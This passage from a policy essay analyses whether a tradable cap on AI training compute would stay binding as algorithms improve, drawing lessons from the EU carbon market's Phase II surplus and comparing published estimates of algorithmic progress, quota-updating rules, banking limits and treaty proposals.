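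A limit on individual training runs can become slack even during a boom. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. A limit set at the compute used for GPT-4.5 would not have constrained GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

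### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Researchers use the term effective compute for the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the computation needed for a given result. If that amount halves every *h* months, then after *t* months under a fixed cap:

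**Effective compute = cap × 2^(t/h)**

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. After eight months, a developer can stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. After two years, or three halvings, the cap allows eight times the original effective compute. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap to one eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over those two years. Developers might use their whole quota throughout, so no surplus would appear even as the cap became less restrictive.

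International credits also raised the effective limit in Phase II, but they added only about 10% to the allowances governments issued over five years. Better algorithms multiply the effective cap on compute, and they do so again every few months. They would also make banking riskier, because an emissions allowance saved for two years still covers one tonne, while a saved unit of compute quota would, in this example, do the work that eight units did when it was saved.

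Without a cap, effective compute also grows because chips improve and companies buy more of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates the combined growth from chips, investment and algorithms at about tenfold a year. A fixed compute cap would stop the growth from chips and investment but not from algorithms.

Barnett points out that progress also weakens the monitoring a cap relies on, because developers could eventually train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to watch. Under MIRI's draft, training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after about four and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that governments would have to monitor a growing amount of computing hardware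 or start by monitoring a large amount.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The eight-month figure is close to the best-known estimate, which comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It comes from a statistical analysis of how a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the year. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false and cites a critic who argued that the true rate of efficiency growth could be as much as nine times slower.

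*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. A study of the prices of freely available models found a halving time of seven and a half months.

Several newer estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, they used three families of Llama models, Meta's freely available language models. The models within each family share the same algorithms and data but differ in training compute.

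In their equation, a model's capability is *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of its algorithms. *k* averaged 0.168 across the Llama families, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on *k*. Using the *k* of one family gives a factor of 4, using that of another gives 20, and the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

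In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a similar approach but measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a person needs. They estimated about 3.5-fold a year from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures algorithmic progress more directly. For each of several benchmark scores, it tracks how fast the least computation used to reach that score has fallen. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Epoch AI's best guess, based on the whole literature, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

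The table applies the formula to each central estimate. The last column gives the time until a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²².

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Halving time (months) | Effective compute after two years under a fixed cap | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, from 231 models up to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 | 7 times | 4.6 |
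| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 6.6 | 12 times | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 | 36 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 | 100 times | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.0 | 260 times | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.0 | 3,600 times | 1.1 |

### Why the estimates differ

The fastest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. This is easier than getting there first, partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The estimates for the period up to 2023 exclude distillation and most gains from post-training.

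The data are also thin. MIRI's results for individual benchmark scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year because each trend line runs through only a few models. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that the results depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew the objection after leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but did not change the median. They still thought the method overstated progress, because developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. But their own forecast for one capability level was a 13-fold fall within a year, much closer to MIRI's median than to the older estimate.

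A more basic difficulty is that all these estimates come from a period when developers kept using more computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure each one's effect. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the computation, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

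Two changes accounted for 88% of the explained progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which modern language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

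If so, much of the measured progress came from the same few inventions yielding larger gains as budgets grew, and a fixed cap would stop that. Tadepalli calculates that gains that did not depend on scale were only about 9% a year, a halving time of roughly eight years. At that rate, effective compute under a fixed cap would rise by about 20% in two years.

That figure is probably too low for a compute cap. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated to 10²³, and did not test improvements in post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms and that models can now do more with the same computation or less. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報)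 reported his remarks in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training budgets change little in that time, so dependence on scale should barely distort the measurements. The companies' internal figures would therefore be a better guide to progress under a cap, and Davidson urges them to publish the data.

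A cap could also slow smaller models' catching up, because distillation needs a larger model to learn from. If governments stopped developers from training more capable models, smaller ones could approach the existing frontier, but passing it would be harder. But AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, so the halving time may now be shorter than it was in data ending in 2025.

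An eight-month halving time is a defensible assumption for a cap, but a cautious regulator would also plan for a much shorter one. To hold capability constant for two years, governments would have to cut the cap to about a seventh of its initial level on the older estimate, or to a hundredth on Epoch AI's. No published estimate is precise enough to set a fixed schedule in a treaty.

### Capping an input instead of the harm

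The EU ETS limits greenhouse gas emissions, which directly cause the harm. If a factory doubles the steel it makes per tonne of CO2, the cap still permits the same total emissions.

A compute cap limits an input to building capable models, which may or may not be dangerous. Capping an input works well if each unit causes a fixed amount of harm. The EU could have capped the carbon in the fuel that plants burn instead of the CO2 they release, with nearly the same effect, because burning a tonne of carbon always produces about 3.7 tonnes of CO2. There is no fixed ratio between computation and capability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that models trained at their limit would become more capable over time. Their proposed treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms.

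Barnett notes that developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a cap on training would not count that computation.

This difference affects what a regulator would see:

| | Demand falls | Algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the quota | Below the cap | Can stay at the cap |
| Price of tradable quota | Falls towards zero | May rise |
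| Capability that developers can reach under the cap | Unchanged | Rises |

The Phase II surplus was visible in the EU's registry and in the falling allowance price. If better algorithms weakened a compute cap, permits could still be fully used and expensive, just as they would be under a tight cap. Regulators would have to test the AI models to notice that the cap had weakened.

### Does efficiency reduce the demand for computation?

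More efficient algorithms could in principle leave quotas unused, because developers would need less computation for each task. Whether that happens depends on how much more people use AI as it becomes cheaper. Suppose new algorithms halve both the computation and the cost per task. Demand for computation would then rise by 50% if people ran three times as many tasks, but fall by 25% if they ran only one and a half times as many.

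So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Yet the largest developers spend several times more on computation each year. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, but total emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more.

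Hardware has followed the same pattern. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much work, but chips remained scarce.

Efficiency may not have caused the growth in demand, since AI models also became more useful and attracted investment for other reasons. But efficiency alone is unlikely to make a compute cap slack while people keep finding new uses for AI. Better algorithms would more likely make each unit of quota more valuable.

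A cap might also make algorithms improve faster, because scarce computation gives developers a stronger reason to use it efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls on chips had this effect on the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched the leading ones at a fraction of the cost.

But developers also need computation to find better algorithms. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

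These effects work in opposite directions. DeepSeek is only one case, and it could also learn from other companies' larger models, which might not exist under a worldwide cap. A limit on individual training runs would probably slow the search for better algorithms less than a cap on total computation would, because developers could still run as many smaller experiments as they liked.

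## Which rules would keep a compute cap tight?

The Phase II cap became slack because governments fixed the number of allowances using old forecasts, let companies bank spare ones without limit, and accepted credits from outside the cap. A compute cap could become slack for the same reasons, but some remedies for carbon would work badly for computation. Three proposals for tradable compute permits appeared in 2026, and none solves all of these problems.

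### What the existing proposals would limit

Bornstein and Bedi give the most detailed design. They would limit the electric power that companies use to run finished models for customers. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would damage research. Each company would receive free allowances according to a formula:

**Allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor**

Output is the computation the company already uses. The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per unit of computation. Regulators could raise the assistance factor to reward, for example, clean energy. Companies could trade or bank allowances.

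Suppose a company runs 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 10 watts per unit and the assistance factor is 1. The company receives allowances for 1,000 watts. If its chips need only 8 watts per unit, it can run 125 units, or run 100 and sell the allowances for the other 200 watts.

The benchmark formula rewards companies for saving power, but it puts no fixed limit on computation because allowances rise with output. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and argue that this will reduce total computation. But if output doubles while the benchmark falls by 20%, companies receive 60% more allowances, and those that match the new benchmark can run twice as much computation as before.

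They also prove that companies use less computation when allowances have a price. In their model, a company pays *a* for each unit and chooses to use (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) units, where *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. An allowance price of *b* raises the cost per unit to *a* + *b*. If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, use falls by half. But they assume that the price is positive. In a market with too many allowances, *b* would be close to zero and the reduction would almost disappear. The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out banking.

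Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the total computation used for high-stakes training runs in each period. Developers would need tradable permits for that computation, and those with better safeguards would need fewer permits per unit.

The broadest version of a compute cap is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which Semafor describes as a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries in the scenario cap the production of AI chips and robots and sell permits to the highest bidder, who can resell them.

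The cap would let production grow fourfold a year. A review of the scenario, *plan a by ai 2040*, quotes its forecast that permits will still be scarce in 2032, at around $200,000 per robot. The forecast depends on a boom that hasn't happened yet. The computing power of AI chips sold is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, the cap would be about four times too high after three years. Basing the cap on expected growth would repeat the mistake made in Phase II.

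### Three ways to update a quota

The simplest way to keep a compute cap tight is to review it at fixed intervals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that proposals for compute treaties already include periodic revision as algorithms improve.

Revising the rules can take years. In 2012 the European Commission listed six ways to repair the carbon market, including cancelling allowances permanently and lowering the cap faster than the planned 1.74% a year. All of them needed new legislation, and the Market Stability Reserve did not start until 2019. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a six-year delay would let effective compute grow about 500-fold under a fixed cap.

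The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a review conference every three years, though they say the interval may need to be shorter. At one doubling every eight months, three years would allow a 23-fold increase. They therefore also let the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

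A single veto would therefore restore the older, looser limit. The EU had the same problem, because its cap stayed the same whenever politicians disagreed. A safer rule would keep a cut in force until both countries agreed to reverse it, though they might refuse to sign a treaty that included it.

Another option is to adjust quotas automatically based on measured use. Regulators could get the data from cloud companies, which rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how these companies could estimate how much computation a customer has used, either from hardware measurements or from the maximum the rented chips could have performed.

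The third option is to lower the cap in line with an index of algorithmic efficiency. The table compares the rules over three years, starting from a cap of 100 units that developers use in full. In the boom, developers keep using the full cap, and algorithms become twice as efficient each year. In the slump, use drops to 40 units in the second year and stays there, and algorithms do not improve.

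| Rule | Boom: effective compute allowed in year 3 | Slump: unused quota in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 400 | 60 |
| Cap equals last year's use | 400 | 0 |
| Cap falls with efficiency | 100 | 60 |
| The lower of the last two | 100 | 0 |

A regulator who wants to guard against both a slump and better algorithms needs two rules. Basing the cap on use accounts for a slump but not for better algorithms, and basing it on efficiency does the reverse.

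Adjusting the cap to match use also gives companies a reason to run pointless jobs to protect next year's quota. The cap in the table could also never rise again after a slump. Bornstein and Bedi's formula avoids that by letting allowances rise with output, but the cap would then also rise in a boom. For a cap meant to limit capability, it is better to let low use reduce the quota and require a separate decision to raise it.

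### Could an efficiency index set the cap?

An index would start at 1 and rise as developers need less computation to reach a fixed set of test scores. The new cap would be the original cap divided by the index. If a model needed 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year and an equally capable one needs 2.5 × 10²³ a year later, the index is 4, and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this idea. It would require developers to give the technical body their code, data and a compute estimate for every training run above 10²² FLOP. The body could test the resulting models and use the results to revise the limits. This would be much better evidence than researchers have now. Ho and colleagues, for example, could calculate reductions in training compute only from models with compute data. But the draft has no formula for the size of each revision and leaves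 that decision to officials.

Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year is too wide for a purely mechanical rule. Under such a rule, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could fall to anywhere between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²³ after one year. A regulator with inspection data could narrow the range, but probably not enough to settle arguments between governments.

Developers would also have a strong reason to hide their progress. If a company finds a method that needs a quarter of the computation and reveals it, the regulator cuts the cap to a quarter and the company gains nothing, but if it keeps the method secret, it can train a model with four times the effective compute. It could also make its test models underperform. Carbon auditors have an easier job because they can check a power station's emissions against the fuel it burns.

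Companies would also lobby over the technical choices behind the index. Ho and colleagues' estimate, for example, depends heavily on which models they compare. Companies near the limit would argue for methods that give a low figure, while rivals far below it might favour methods that give a high one.

Governments could reduce the secrecy by making companies publish their algorithms, as *Plan A* proposes. This would also remove much of the incentive to race for better algorithms, since competitors would get them too. But publication works only if governments can suppress secret projects, and the review of *Plan A* expresses doubt that they can. Barnett points out that states unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research.

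A cap would probably not stop the index from rising. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates what share of known innovations would have fitted under different compute limits, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much. The cap would have to keep falling until nobody could enforce it. Even the small clusters that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. An index can therefore keep a cap tight for a few years, but keeping it tight for longer would also require restrictions on algorithmic research.

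A cap that falls automatically at a cautious, published rate is probably the most workable version. The cap would fall faster if there were evidence of faster progress, and the governments involved would have to agree before the decline could be slowed. Errors in the index would then matter less, and hiding progress would no longer keep the cap at its old level.

### Why saved computation is more dangerous than saved carbon

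A tonne of CO2 does about the same harm in 2018 as in 2012, so a company that saves an allowance for six years does little extra harm to the climate. Saved compute quotas are different because a developer can pool them into one very large training run. The resulting model may be able to do things that no number of smaller models could.

Suppose a developer has a quota of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year and uses half of it for five years, in runs of at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With unlimited banking, it starts the sixth year with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP saved, plus its new quota. It can then train a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 times its previous largest run, although it has never exceeded its quota. If algorithms have become twice as efficient every eight months, matching that run with the algorithms of five years earlier would take more than 10²⁸ FLOP.

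Regulators could make quota expire, discount saved quota, or limit the size of each run. The table shows what each rule would allow in the sixth year, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The discount halves the value of saved quota every eight months, and the developer adds to its savings at the end of each year.

| Rule | Saved quota | Total available | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited banking | 5 | 7 | 7 |
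| Expiry after one year | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Discounting | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited banking with a limit per run | 5 | 7 | 0.5 |

Expiry is the easiest rule to enforce, but developers would hurry to use their quotas before the end of the year, and the permit price would fall to zero in a slump, as it did at the end of Phase I. Discounting is gentler and still limits savings, which in this example would never exceed 1.55 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the discount rate depends on the same uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress as the index. If algorithms are actually improving tenfold a year, halving savings every eight months is far too slow.

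The limit per run addresses the danger most directly. It has to cover all the computation that goes into a model, or a developer could train one model in several stages and count each stage separately. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers could do this by moving a partly trained model between cloud companies. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. A limit per run also has to fall as algorithms improve, and it doesn't stop developers from running many smaller experiments. Combining it with expiry after a year would control both the largest run and the total.

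A developer needs chips as well as a quota. If it owned just enough chips to use its yearly quota, the run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take three and a half years. But it could rent more, and they would be cheap in a slump. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China limit chip production to prevent stockpiling. Such a limit would have to start early. Barnett expects that some states may stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, much as companies hurried to use credits before the EU banned them.

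Banking is much less risky under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, because they want to limit the power used to run models, and a saved megawatt causes no more pollution when a company uses it together with others.

### What would count as a credit from outside?

Some parts of the designs by Christoph and by Bornstein and Bedi could increase supply in a similar way to CDM credits, although neither design includes such credits. In Christoph's design, a developer with good safeguards might need only half a permit for each unit of computation. If the regulator issued 100 permits and every developer qualified, developers could use 200 units in total. To keep the total fixed, the regulator would have to raise the requirement for everyone as more developers qualified.

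Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor works the same way. A factor of 1.2 for companies that use hydropower would give them 20% more allowances, and the total would rise unless other companies received fewer.

Extra quota for retired chips would resemble an offset more closely. Much of the reduction it rewarded would not be real, because chips last only a few years and companies would have switched off many of them anyway. A company could destroy 1,000 obsolete chips and receive quota for computation that those chips were never going to do. In a slump, companies would also retire more chips and earn more extra quota just when too much was already available. Scher and colleagues instead count broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

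Governments could also reward developers for paying non-member states to compute less. But nobody could observe how much those states would have computed otherwise, and inspectors might not be allowed in to check. A state could also stay outside the treaty, threaten to expand its computing, and then charge for holding back. Scher and colleagues instead propose refusing to sell chips to non-members. *Plan A* likewise would bring one source of outside computation under control. If production of consumer chips were on course to double, governments could cap them too or require designs that cannot train AI, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

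Safety work has the best claim to extra quota. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve runs above the limit for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to a veto by either country. Their draft doesn't limit the total quantity of these exemptions. It does control timing better than Phase II did, because officials approve each exemption and nobody has a right to one years in advance.

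It is harder to check that the safety research is real. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is difficult to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and that genuine safety research can also have that effect. A tight cap would give developers a strong reason to describe their work as safety research.

Governments could avoid this problem by reserving part of the existing quota for safety research, and the AI Futures Project has proposed such minimum shares. In Gan's model, moving computation from customers to safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without increasing total computation. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is not a forecast, but it does show that safety work can grow without a looser cap. Research mislabelled as safety work would still waste the reserved share, but it would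 not add to the total.

### Objections

Companies could reasonably complain that changing the cap every few months makes investment too risky. Gan cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic warns that it may be left with unsuitable leased infrastructure if its needs change. The European Commission similarly feared that a managed carbon price would come to depend on political decisions and on guesses about them. A published rule would help, since investors could at least plan for a steady decline. Companies would also lose less if the cap applied only to training, because they could still use their chips to run existing models.

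Governments may be harder to persuade because an automatic cut preserves their existing ranking. If the United States has a quota of 70 and China has one of 30, halving both leaves the ratio unchanged. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Other ways of dividing quotas have opponents too. According to the review of *Plan A*, the United States would probably object to robot caps based on how many robots each country already has, while caps based on population would reduce China's lead in robots.

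There is little sign of a deal so far. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

The most important objection for the design is that a market may be the wrong tool. Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever plant emits it. But if ten developers each have a quota of 10²⁵ FLOP, trading lets the richest one buy them all and train a single model with 10²⁶. That model may be more dangerous than ten smaller ones, even though the total compute is the same. This is why the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that specify thresholds prohibit training above a certain size, whatever a developer is willing to pay.

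Christoph accepts that computation is not itself the harm, and sees permits as one layer of regulation alongside model evaluations and incident reports, which is a sensible role for them. Governments could set a limit on each run that no developer could exceed by buying permits, and let developers trade permits for computation below that limit. Trading would then allocate the permitted computation without changing how large a model anyone may train.
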